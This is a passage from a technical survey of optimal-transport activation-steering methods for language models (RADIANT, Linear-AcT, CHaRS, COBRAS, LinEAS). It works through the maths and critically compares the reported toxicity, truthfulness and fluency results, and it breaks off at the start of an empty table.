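For a flagged head, RADIANT looks for an affine map $a\mapsto Ga+g$, where $G$ is a full matrix that can mix the head's units. Unlike Linear-AcT, it doesn't aim at the distribution of the desirable examples. It looks for the smallest change after which the classifier would accept the activations with probability at least $1-\gamma$. If the flagged activations form a bell curve with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, the new mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ minimise

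$$\lVert\mu-\hat\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}-\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \vartheta+\theta^\top\mu+\Gamma\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}\le0 .$$

Here $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ define the classifier, which flags an activation when $\vartheta+\theta^\top a\ge0$. $\Gamma$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $1-\gamma$, about 1.64 for 95%. In one dimension, the cost equals the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions. The researchers solve the problem by semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimisation, in just under a minute per head.

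In a one-dimensional example, the boundary is at 0 and the flagged activations have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If 95% of them must be accepted, the solution that moves them least puts them all at a single point on the boundary, because removing the spread takes less movement than shifting the mean further. To prevent this collapse, Nguyen and colleagues suggest requiring the new spread to be at least that of the desirable activations. If that is also 1, the mean has to move to $-1.64$.

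In their experiments, though, they tune $\Gamma$ directly and mostly use 15. In the example, that would send the mean to $-15$, where the corresponding $\gamma$ is about $4\times10^{-51}$. At that setting the probability guarantee no longer has a practical meaning, and $\Gamma$ works like any other steering strength. On Llama-7B, raising $\Gamma$ from 5 to 15 improved the TruthfulQA score from 26.1% to 40.4%, but at 20 the score fell to 36.6% as more answers became uninformative. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, as judged by two fine-tuned language models.

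Without steering, Llama-7B scores 21.2%, and ITI raises this to 26.5%. Llama3-8B goes from 32.9% to 37.8% with RADIANT and 35.9% with ITI. Llama2-chat-13B goes from 51.9% to 63.7% with RADIANT and 57.0% with ITI. The edits make answers take 3% to 5% longer to generate.

The classifiers' error rates cast doubt on how selective the method is. These rates are averages on validation data over all the classifiers trained for Llama-7B.

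| $\alpha$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 29.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 34.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 40.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 34.2 |

At the chosen value of 2.5, the average classifier also flags 78% of the desirable examples. The vote may be more selective than a single head, but the score rises as the classifiers become less discriminating, until they flag almost everything. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the maps. Swapping components between the two methods supports this. Applying ITI's shift to the heads that RADIANT selects scored 26.9%, hardly more than ITI alone, while applying RADIANT's maps to the heads that ITI selects scored 36.7%.

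Nguyen and colleagues compare RADIANT on toxicity with MiMiC, an affine transport map that matches the mean and covariance of desirable activations. Both methods reduced the measured toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.25 to 0.09. Under GPT-2-XL, RADIANT's text had a perplexity of 27.1 and MiMiC's had 30.7, compared with 24.7 for the unsteered model. The methods differ in their detection steps and their maps, so the comparison doesn't show whether RADIANT's better fluency comes from its detection step or its map.

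## Maps that treat units jointly or in clusters

Linear-AcT and LinEAS both map each unit separately, so the change to one unit's activation cannot depend on another unit's value. This matters when the source and target examples differ mainly in how units vary together.

### A difference that no single unit shows

Per-unit optimal transport can miss differences in how units vary together. For example, two units might each be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 on both the source and target examples, but have a correlation of +0.8 on the source examples and −0.8 on the target examples. Because each unit's own distribution is the same on both sides, the best per-unit map is the identity, and a mean shift also changes nothing. But if the next layer adds the two units, the sum has a variance of 3.6 on the source examples and 0.4 on the target examples.

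The optimal joint map multiplies the pair of activations by a matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.67&-1.33\\-1.33&1.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

The optimal map moves (1, 1), a common activation in the source, to (0.33, 0.33), and the rare (1, −1) to (3, −3). The squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1.6, but comparing them one unit at a time gives a distance of zero. Flipping the sign of one unit would also turn the source into the target, but with an average squared movement of 4.

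### From two units to thousands

For multivariate bell curves with means $m_a,m_b$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_a,\Sigma_b$, the optimal map is

$$T(x)=m_b+A(x-m_a),\qquad A=\Sigma_a^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_a^{1/2}\Sigma_b\Sigma_a^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_a^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $A$ is the only symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that satisfies $A\Sigma_aA=\Sigma_b$. In the example, the variance along the axis where both units rise together falls from 1.8 to 0.2, so $A$ scales that axis by $\sqrt{0.2/1.8}=1/3$. It stretches the other axis by a factor of 3. If the units are uncorrelated on both sides, $A$ is diagonal and the map applies the one-dimensional bell-curve formula to each unit separately. If the covariances are equal, the map only shifts the mean.

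*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) states this formula correctly in the main text, but the appendix has $\Sigma_a^{1/2}$ as the last factor. In the two-unit example, the misprinted matrix is 0.6 times the identity, so it leaves the correlation at +0.8.

The joint map is hard to estimate. A layer of Gemma2-2B has 2,304 units, so each covariance matrix contains about 2.7 million distinct numbers. A matrix estimated from 500 source examples has nonzero variance along at most 499 of 2,304 independent directions, so the inverse square root in the formula doesn't exist. Adding a small constant $\delta$ to every variance makes the inverse square root exist, but the map is still unreliable. Along a direction where the source examples happen not to vary and the target examples have variance 1, the map stretches activations by about $1/\sqrt\delta$,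 which is tenfold for $\delta=0.01$.

More data helps only slowly. Suppose all 2,304 units were independent with variance 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result in random matrix theory, variances estimated from 10,000 examples would still range from about 0.27 to 2.19, depending on the direction. A map fitted between two such samples from the same distribution would visibly distort activations, although the correct map would leave them unchanged. Storage is a smaller problem. Full matrices for 52 layers of Gemma2-2B take about 1.1 GB, compared with 0.91 MB for Linear-AcT.

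Some methods still use the joint map, but only in a few places. *SAKE* (2025) uses it for knowledge editing, which aims to change a particular fact in a model's answers, and maps only the final token's activation in the last hidden state. MiMiC, the earlier method that matches means and covariances, also uses a full matrix. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* compares MiMiC with Linear-AcT on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two methods' toxicity scores differ by at most 0.005 on every model. On TruthfulQA, MiMiC gives true answers more often than Linear-AcT on three of the four models, but less informative answers on all four. The correlations between units are real, but this comparison gives little evidence that matching them helps.

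### Clusters in place of covariances

CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering), a method by Abdullaev and colleagues, assumes that a concept may occupy several separate regions of activation space. Insults and threats are both toxic, for instance, but may call for different shifts. CHaRS divides the source and target activations into $K$ clusters each, matches source clusters to target clusters, and gives each source cluster its own shift.

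K-means forms the clusters by alternately assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the source and target centres, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ the shares of examples in each cluster. The researchers assume that matched clusters have equal covariances, because estimating a covariance matrix for every cluster is even harder than estimating one. Each matched pair then needs only a shift instead of a full Gaussian map, and the cost of matching two clusters is the squared distance between their centres, $C_{ij}=\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2$.

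The matching is one of Kantorovich's plans, with an extra term that discourages all-or-nothing assignments:

$$\min_P\ \sum_{ij}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the weight that goes from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. Each row of $P$ must sum to its source cluster's share, and each column to its target cluster's share. This problem is called entropic optimal transport. Its solution has the form $P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,v_j$, so the only unknowns are one factor per row and one per column. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until both have the correct sums.

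In a one-dimensional example, two source clusters lie at 0 and 10, each with half of the source examples, two target clusters lie at 2 and 16, each with half of the target examples, and $\varepsilon=100$. After the first rescaling of the rows, the columns sum to 0.68 and 0.32 instead of 0.5 each. Rescaling the columns corrects this but leaves the rows summing to 0.40 and 0.60. A second round brings the row sums to 0.46 and 0.54, and with further rounds they converge to 0.5. Each source cluster then sends 80% of its weight to the nearer target and 20% to the other.

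CHaRS next averages the destinations of each cluster, which gives the cluster a single shift $D_i$, and moves a new activation $x$ by a mixture of these shifts:

$$D_i=\frac1{p_i}\sum_jP_{ij}b_j-a_i,\qquad T(x)=x+\alpha\sum_iw_i(x)D_i,\qquad w_i(x)\propto p_i\,e^{-\lVert x-a_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1 and are larger for nearby clusters, especially when the bandwidth $\sigma$ is small. With one cluster, the method is an ordinary mean shift.

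| $\varepsilon$ | Weight sent to the nearer target | Shift of the cluster at 0 | Shift of the cluster at 10 | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| 100 | 80% | +4.77 | +3.23 | +4 |
| Very large | 50% | +9 | −1 | +4 |

When $\varepsilon$ is very large, both clusters map to 9, the overall target mean, where there is no target cluster. Some blurring stabilises the matching, but too much merges groups that the method was supposed to keep apart.

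Clusters are also a poor substitute for covariances in the two-unit example above. K-means with $K=2$ splits the source along its long axis, and each source centre is equally far from both target centres. The transport plan therefore divides each source cluster evenly between the two target clusters, which moves both source clusters towards the origin. If each activation receives only its own cluster's shift, the correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.53, which still has the wrong sign, and each unit's variance falls from the correct value of 1 to 0.43. CHaRS suits distributions with distinct groups, but not a single group whose units have the wrong correlation.

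### How CHaRS compares with Linear-AcT

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS layer by layer, as Rodríguez and colleagues do with Linear-AcT, and used the same prompts and measures.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 2.93 | 10.77 | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 4.60 | 14.62 | 51.77 |
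| CHaRS | 0.53 | 3.63 | 15.06 | 50.69 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 4.80 | 14.60 | 9.17 | 65.52 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 7.73 | 9.32 | 64.64 |
| CHaRS | 1.23 | 4.80 | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.43 | 10.27 | 10.13 | 74.26 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 6.10 | 10.36 | 73.65 |
| CHaRS | 1.03 | 4.97 | 10.61 | 73.41 |

The largest relative reduction is 43%, from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma2-2B, the classifier's gap is one or two continuations in a run of 1,000. A variant that keeps only the main directions in which the clusters' shifts differ performs about as well.

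The CHaRS paper reports that its method doesn't harm general language ability relative to Linear-AcT. But in its results, CHaRS raises Wikipedia perplexity two to four and a half times as much as Linear-AcT does, and MMLU scores are lower on all three models. These losses are small in absolute terms, but CHaRS may remove more toxicity because it steers more strongly. A comparison at one strength per method can't rule this out.

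The image results look better. The researchers steered FLUX.1 with maps fitted on 512 captions, with and without added style words, and generated images from 60 other captions. CHaRS reached its highest cyberpunk score at a strength of 0.8 while its CLIPScore stayed above 0.26. Linear-AcT needed a higher strength, and its CLIPScore fell as the style grew stronger. In a study with 44 participants, people preferred CHaRS for style in 79% of sketch comparisons and 54% of cyberpunk comparisons, and for fidelity to the caption in 63% and 60%. The style preference is clear for sketch but may be chance for cyberpunk, where the reported standard deviation is 3.4 points.

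In one odd cyberpunk example, the caption described a man in front of some horses, but strong steering replaced the horses with cars. The researchers count this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport, though someone who asked for horses might disagree.

The most extensive tests of CHaRS concern jailbreaking, where it usually beat a plain mean shift by a few points. The researchers also tested the equal-covariance assumption by giving each cluster its own variance in every unit, which lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 95.2% to 86.5%. Adding the variances gives the map slopes, which the field had introduced to improve on shifts, yet it lowered the rate even with a single cluster, from 91.4% to 85.6%. The researchers suggest that there were too few examples to estimate the variances well.

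### When many shifts amount to one

CHaRS with one cluster is a mean shift, so the obvious comparison on toxicity is with a mean shift. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, makes it, and begins with a short proof. Average the shifts $D_i$ with the cluster shares as weights. Because every target cluster receives exactly its own share, the destinations average to the overall target mean:

$$\sum_ip_iD_i=\sum_jq_jb_j-\sum_ip_ia_i=m_b-m_a .$$

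The transport plan cancels out, which is why the last column of the small table above is +4 in every row. A clustered map can therefore differ from a mean shift only for activations whose weights $w_i(x)$ differ from the cluster shares $p_i$.

At the default settings of the released CHaRS code for toxicity, the average push differs from the mean shift by at most 2.7% of its length. The difference is small because the code forms four clusters from the average activations of whole comments, then steers single tokens. The four cluster centres lie close together and far from any one token, so a token is at nearly the same distance from each.

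Makarov then steered Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B on 3,000 toxic prompts. When applied to a single layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the mean shift produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts. To steer at every layer, Makarov used the original CHaRS code and set equivalence limits in advance of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. CHaRS and Mean-AcT were equivalent within these limits in all eight tests, which covered both measures, both models and two strengths.

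This doesn't refute CHaRS's published lead over Linear-AcT, because Linear-AcT is a different baseline and the study didn't include Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. But if the same defaults produced the published toxicity figures, treating clusters differently can hardly explain them. A more likely reason is that Linear-AcT leaves values outside the source range unchanged when it suppresses a concept, while CHaRS moves every token.

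Makarov also built a clustered map that does depend on the input. This "selective" map has 32 clusters of individual tokens, a small $\varepsilon$ and a narrow bandwidth. A third map, used as a control, has the same clusters and plan but a wide bandwidth, and it does not use the cluster shares. It therefore gives nearly every token the same push, in a slightly different direction from the mean shift.

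Each map is compared with the mean shift in two ways. The equal-strength comparison uses the same $\alpha$ for both. The matched-toxicity comparison sets the mean shift's strength to give the same toxicity as the map, then checks which text is more fluent. The figures show each map's difference from the mean shift.

| Map | Strength | Toxicity at equal strength, Gemma | Toxicity at equal strength, Granite | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Granite |
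|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | 2 | +5% | +1% | +0.4% | +0.2% |
| | 3 | +2% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| Selective | 2 | −16% | −29% | −3.4% | −7.2% |
| | 3 | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant | 2 | −22% | −14% | −1.8% | −2.2% |
| | 3 | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

The selective map improves on the mean shift at high strength. At equal strength its text is somewhat less fluent, with perplexity 17% higher on Granite at strength 3, but the mean shift would need a strength of about 4.4 to remove as much toxicity, and its text would then be worse. Two classifiers trained on other data confirm the larger reduction in toxicity on Granite, but only one does on Gemma, and only at strength 3.

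The nearly constant map hardly distinguishes between tokens, yet it achieves a good part of the same gain, so some of the benefit comes from a better single vector. On Gemma, the two maps don't differ significantly in toxicity at strengths 2 and 3. Makarov leaves open how much of the remaining benefit comes from treating tokens differently. The study also leaves open whether optimal transport is needed at all, because it tried no other way of pairing the same clusters. In their jailbreaking tests, Abdullaev and colleagues also tried sending each cluster to its nearest neighbour, which came within one percentage point of the transport plan once they tuned the number of clusters.

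The selective map is very sensitive to $\varepsilon$. With the large value in the CHaRS code, text at strength 3 collapses into repeated fragments. The small example suggests that this happens because a blurred plan sends every cluster to the same point, so the cluster at 0 moves by +9 and the one at 10 by −1. These shifts average out for every token when the bandwidth is wide, but when it is narrow, each token gets its own cluster's full shift, which includes a large sideways component.

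The clusters are also less meaningful than the motivation for CHaRS suggests, because k-means mostly sorted the tokens by their role in a sentence rather than by kind of toxicity. Most of the largest token clusters contain function words and other frequent words, while profanity and slurs are concentrated in the clusters with the longest shifts.

Makarov also tested whether the gain survives quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, using INT8 (eight bits per weight) and NF4 (four bits). At strength 3, the selective map still left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Maps fitted on the original model also worked on the NF4 version, so a user needn't refit the selective map for each compressed copy. Transferring it instead of refitting did not significantly increase toxicity, and the confidence intervals put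 any increase at no more than 14% of the toxicity that the mean shift leaves.

These results cover two small models and one behaviour, and Makarov chose the map settings partly based on pilot runs on the same prompts. Strong steering also raised perplexity on harmless prompts, by 23% to 37% at strength 3 across all the maps, including the mean shift.

### A bridge on the sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduces COBRAS, which compares each activation with individual examples rather than with clusters. In the four models tested, the lengths of the activation vectors vary by only 2.5% to 7.3% around their mean in each layer, so COBRAS ignores length when it moves them. It treats activations as points on a sphere, moves them along its surface and then restores their original lengths.

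The theory behind it is the Schrödinger bridge. Imagine particles that wander at random over the sphere. Someone observes them in one distribution at the start and in a quite different one at the end. The bridge is the random process that connects the two observations while departing as little as possible from pure wandering. If $Q$ is the wandering process, $p_-$ the distribution of undesired activations and $p_+$ that of desired ones, the bridge solves

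$$\min_P\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_0=p_-,\ P_1=p_+ ,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

This reduces to almost the same problem as matching clusters. Given its start and end points, a particle's path is still random wandering, so only the pairing of starts and ends has to be found. With squared distance on the sphere as the cost, that pairing is an entropic transport plan between individual examples, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds it. The row and column factors, $u$ and $v$ above, become two potentials, $\varphi$ for the undesired examples and $\psi$ for the desired ones.

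COBRAS uses these potentials for both steering and the safety check. To steer, it moves an activation in the direction in which $\log(\psi/\varphi)$ grows fastest. In practice, this direction is a weighted average of the directions towards desired examples minus a weighted average of the directions towards undesired ones, with more weight on nearby examples. It takes several short steps and recomputes the direction after each.

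The check uses the product $\varphi\psi$, which in the theory is proportional to the density of the bridge's particles at a given place and time. A very low product indicates that a prompt is far from anything the examples cover, and the gate described earlier then weakens or switches off steering.

Much of this motivates the method without guaranteeing its results. The implementation approximates the potentials by sums over examples, and the researchers note that their theory doesn't show that the practical rule is optimal. The length of each step also depends on the angle to the difference in means and a setting chosen by the user, not on the transport plan. The method therefore doesn't ensure that steered activations match the target distribution, which was the purpose of transport in Linear-AcT.

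The results are still strong. The table gives the toxicity score from Perspective API and a TruthfulQA score that combines the truthfulness and informativeness of the answers.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | CAA | MiMiC | Linear-AcT | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | TruthfulQA (%) | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| | Toxicity | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA (%) | 36.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 66.4 |
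| | Toxicity | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA (%) | 43.0 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 68.1 |
| | Toxicity | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA (%) | 64.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| | Toxicity | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.114 |

COBRAS also has the highest win rate for helpfulness on every model, though some of its leads are small, such as 40.3% against 40.0% for Linear-AcT on Falcon-7B. CAA only adds a vector, but it reduces toxicity more than both affine transport maps on all four models, so a more complex map does not guarantee a stronger effect. On Falcon-7B, CAA's very low toxicity came with a perplexity of 75.6, compared with 15.3 for COBRAS.

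To test the gate on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers fitted each method on TruthfulQA and then measured accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. COBRAS stayed close to the unsteered models, while several other methods lost much accuracy, especially on GSM8K. The gate seems to explain most of this difference. When the researchers added a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, to CAA, COBRAS and two other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, all four kept nearly their full accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores fell with this simpler gate, from 68.1% to 63.6% for COBRAS and from 63.5% to 61.7% for SphericalSteer, which rotates activations on the sphere.

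COBRAS is also slower than the affine maps because it compares each new activation with the stored examples at every step. This makes generation 32% slower. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduces the slowdown to 7% but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

### Models that fill in masked text

All the language models discussed so far write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several passes, using the words already in place on both sides. According to *ILRR* (2026), such models, including LLaDA and Dream, match established left-to-right models even on mathematical reasoning and code, but researchers have done far less work on steering them.

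Transport applies to masked diffusion language models with little change, because their layers also compute activation vectors. Each pass recomputes the activations from the current text, so a shift in one pass affects the next only through the words the model has filled in. A map fitted on complete prompts may suit late passes better than early ones, when the text is still mostly blanks.

*An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* fits an affine map that matches the first and second moments of pooled activations from contrasting prompts, as the Gaussian formula does. It treats activation addition, mean shifts and directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a chosen direction, as special cases of the same affine form. On two versions of LLaDA and one of Dream, the map improved instruction-following accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage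 points in the reported examples, without slowing generation. The gain is substantial for such a simple intervention, but the accuracy figures alone don't show how much a mean shift would have achieved.

*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) uses both a mean shift and a per-unit map that it calls diagonal ACT. The map's slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, which is the formula for Gaussian distributions. Despite the similar name, Linear-AcT instead fits its map by regression on sorted samples. The paper applies both of its methods to a fixed range of middle and late layers, 9 to 24 in its main setting, without searching for the best layers for either.

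## Reducing toxic and harmful text

Most papers on transport maps test them on toxicity first, since a small classifier can score thousands of continuations with little compute. Rodríguez and colleagues originally tested Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, using 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in each of five runs. The results below use the layers and strength that worked best for each method while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1.

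### Linear-AcT and the plain mean shift

In the table, output perplexity is the perplexity of the continuations under Mistral-7B.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Output perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 13.43 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 9.04 | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0 |
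| ITI-C | 0.74 | 5.36 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 4.10 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 4.14 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 5.57 | 15.73 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| AURA | 1.90 | 8.12 | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5 |
| ITI-C | 1.60 | 6.53 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 5.60 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 6.68 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

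Linear-AcT cuts the toxicity rate measured by the classifier by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B, and lowers MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points. ActAdd hardly changes toxicity. AURA reduces it by about half on Gemma and two thirds on Llama, with almost no loss on MMLU.

The mean shift does just as well, though. On Gemma its rate is 0.02 percentage points lower than Linear-AcT's, with a spread of ±0.44 for the mean shift and ±0.21 for Linear-AcT. If these are standard deviations over the five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, roughly ten times the difference itself. On Llama the two methods' classifier results are again too close to distinguish, but the mean shift has the lower rate when a language model judges the text (5.6% against 6.7%, a gap of nearly three standard errors).

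On Gemma, Linear-AcT also raises Wikipedia perplexity more than the mean shift does (0.81 against 0.23). The same order holds when the researchers steer the attention outputs (0.23 against 0.11) or the feed-forward outputs (0.92 against 0.35). On Llama's attention outputs, the two methods tie. So fitting the slope did not measurably reduce toxicity here, and it made ordinary text slightly harder to predict on one of the two models. Perplexity may rise more because toxic text tends to have the narrower distribution, so the fitted slopes are often above 1 and stretch the activations of ordinary text too.

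ITI-C is closer to the transport methods than the headline factors suggest. Its classifier rate on Gemma is 0.18 points above Linear-AcT's, about one and a half standard errors. The gap on Gemma is clearer in the judge's ratings, but those ratings put ITI-C marginally ahead of Linear-AcT on Llama. Picking each setting by its test result also makes a method with many settings to try, such as ITI-C, look better than it is.

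ITI-C is more sensitive than Linear-AcT to the choice of layer. On Gemma, 0.74% of continuations are toxic when ITI-C steers the attention outputs, 3.08% when it steers the normalisation layers after the blocks, and 4.50% when it steers the feed-forward outputs. With Linear-AcT, the corresponding figures are 0.90%, 0.56% and 1.30%. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that transport is robust to the choice of layer, but this later proved less true of other models.

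A method could also lower toxicity by making the model write the same bland sentence every time. To check for this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much each continuation's word sequences overlap with those of the others. A set of identical texts scores 1. Over four runs of 1,000 continuations, the unsteered model scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, Mean-AcT 0.140 and ITI-C 0.144. The slope in Linear-AcT does seem to help here, since its score is about four standard errors below Mean-AcT's. But all the scores are low, and a reader would probably not notice the difference.

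### LinEAS with 32 sentences

In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, the preprint of the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) extended the test to four models and used far fewer examples, fitting each method on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. They tested the methods on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and all 2,546 prompts of the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset (TET), which draws much more toxic text from the same models.

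The reinforcement-learning baseline trains a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) using rewards from the same classifier that later scores the test continuations. The table gives the percentage of continuations this classifier flags.

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Reinforcement learning | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RTP | 3.00 | 1.07 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
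| | TET | 23.09 | 7.94 | 18.16 | 13.88 | 12.70 |
| Gemma2-2B | RTP | 4.00 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.73 |
| | TET | 13.39 | 3.47 | 7.15 | 7.76 | 4.02 |
| DeepSeek-7B | RTP | 4.30 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| | TET | 18.62 | 5.07 | 15.18 | 11.08 | 12.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RTP | 3.92 | 1.30 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| | TET | 25.16 | 6.59 | 20.68 | 16.04 | 15.39 |

LinEAS beats Linear-AcT on three of the four models, by a large margin on Gemma2-2B and a modest one on the two Qwen models. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT is slightly ahead on both prompt sets. LinEAS has small side effects. Wikipedia perplexity rises by at most 0.67, and MMLU falls by less than one point on every model.

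How LinEAS compares with reinforcement learning depends on the prompts. On RTP, LinEAS matches reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B and does slightly better on Gemma2-2B. On TET, reinforcement learning does better on every model, and on the two 7-billion-parameter models it leaves less than half as much toxic text as LinEAS. Some of that lead may come from learning what this particular classifier flags. Still, the preprint's description of LinEAS as "often on par" with reinforcement learning mainly fits the smaller models on RTP, which has the easier prompts.

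Asking the model to avoid toxic text worked worse than any of these. Putting the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt raised toxicity on RTP for three of the four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from 3.9% to 6.8%. On TET, the instruction lowered toxicity by one to four points.

The final version of *LinEAS* gives the same results as the preprint for both Linear-AcT and LinEAS on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma2-2B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the two methods is wider on both RTP and TET, where LinEAS scores 14.95% and Linear-AcT 21.64%. The Linear-AcT figures for this model are close to the preprint's figures for steering the normalisation layers (2.77% on RTP and 20.57% on TET), whereas those in the table above are for steering the attention outputs. The gap may therefore have widened because the researchers steered different layers, not because LinEAS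 improved.

### More sentences, smaller lead

The preprint repeats the comparison with 1,024 sentences on each side. LinEAS then trains for 10,000 steps, on batches of 32.

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Reinforcement learning | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RTP | 3.00 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| | TET | 23.09 | 3.93 | 15.50 | 11.61 | 12.56 |
| Gemma2-2B | RTP | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
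| | TET | 13.39 | 1.68 | 2.68 | 6.08 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek-7B | RTP | 4.30 | 0.90 | 1.77 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| | TET | 18.62 | 1.95 | 10.70 | 9.39 | 9.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RTP | 3.92 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| | TET | 25.16 | 5.28 | 18.18 | 13.60 | 13.92 |

Extra data improves Linear-AcT's results in all eight rows and removes most of LinEAS's lead. On RTP, LinEAS is ahead on three models by no more than 0.13 points. On TET, it is slightly behind on three models and clearly better only on Gemma2-2B.

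On Gemma2-2B, however, ITI-C beats both. It leaves 0.30% toxic continuations on RTP, lower even than reinforcement learning, and 2.68% on TET. It also degrades the model less than LinEAS, with 52.0% on MMLU against 51.3% and a Wikipedia perplexity of 14.7 against 15.8. ITI-C, which applies a fixed shift along a classifier's direction, is thus the best of the lightweight methods on this model when it has enough examples to find that direction.

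The preprint's caption for these results doesn't match the table. According to the caption, LinEAS outperforms all other methods on TET by a large margin, but either Linear-AcT or ITI-C has a lower TET rate on every model. The caption's claim that LinEAS keeps a higher MMLU score than Linear-AcT on every model is true only for DeepSeek-7B. The caption also gives 0.68% for Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B where the table has 1.07%, so it probably describes an older set of results.

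The main advantage of LinEAS is that it needs fewer examples. On three of the models tested on RTP, its maps learned from 32 sentences either beat Linear-AcT's maps learned from 1,024 or come within a quarter of a point of them. This advantage may depend on the set-up, because unweighted Linear-AcT beat LinEAS on one of two models in the study that weighted examples by influence.

### Steering the wrong layers

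Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also used the 32-sentence maps to compare steering at the attention outputs with steering at the normalisation layers that have "post" in their names. The figures are toxicity rates on RTP in per cent.

| Model | Layers | Unsteered | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
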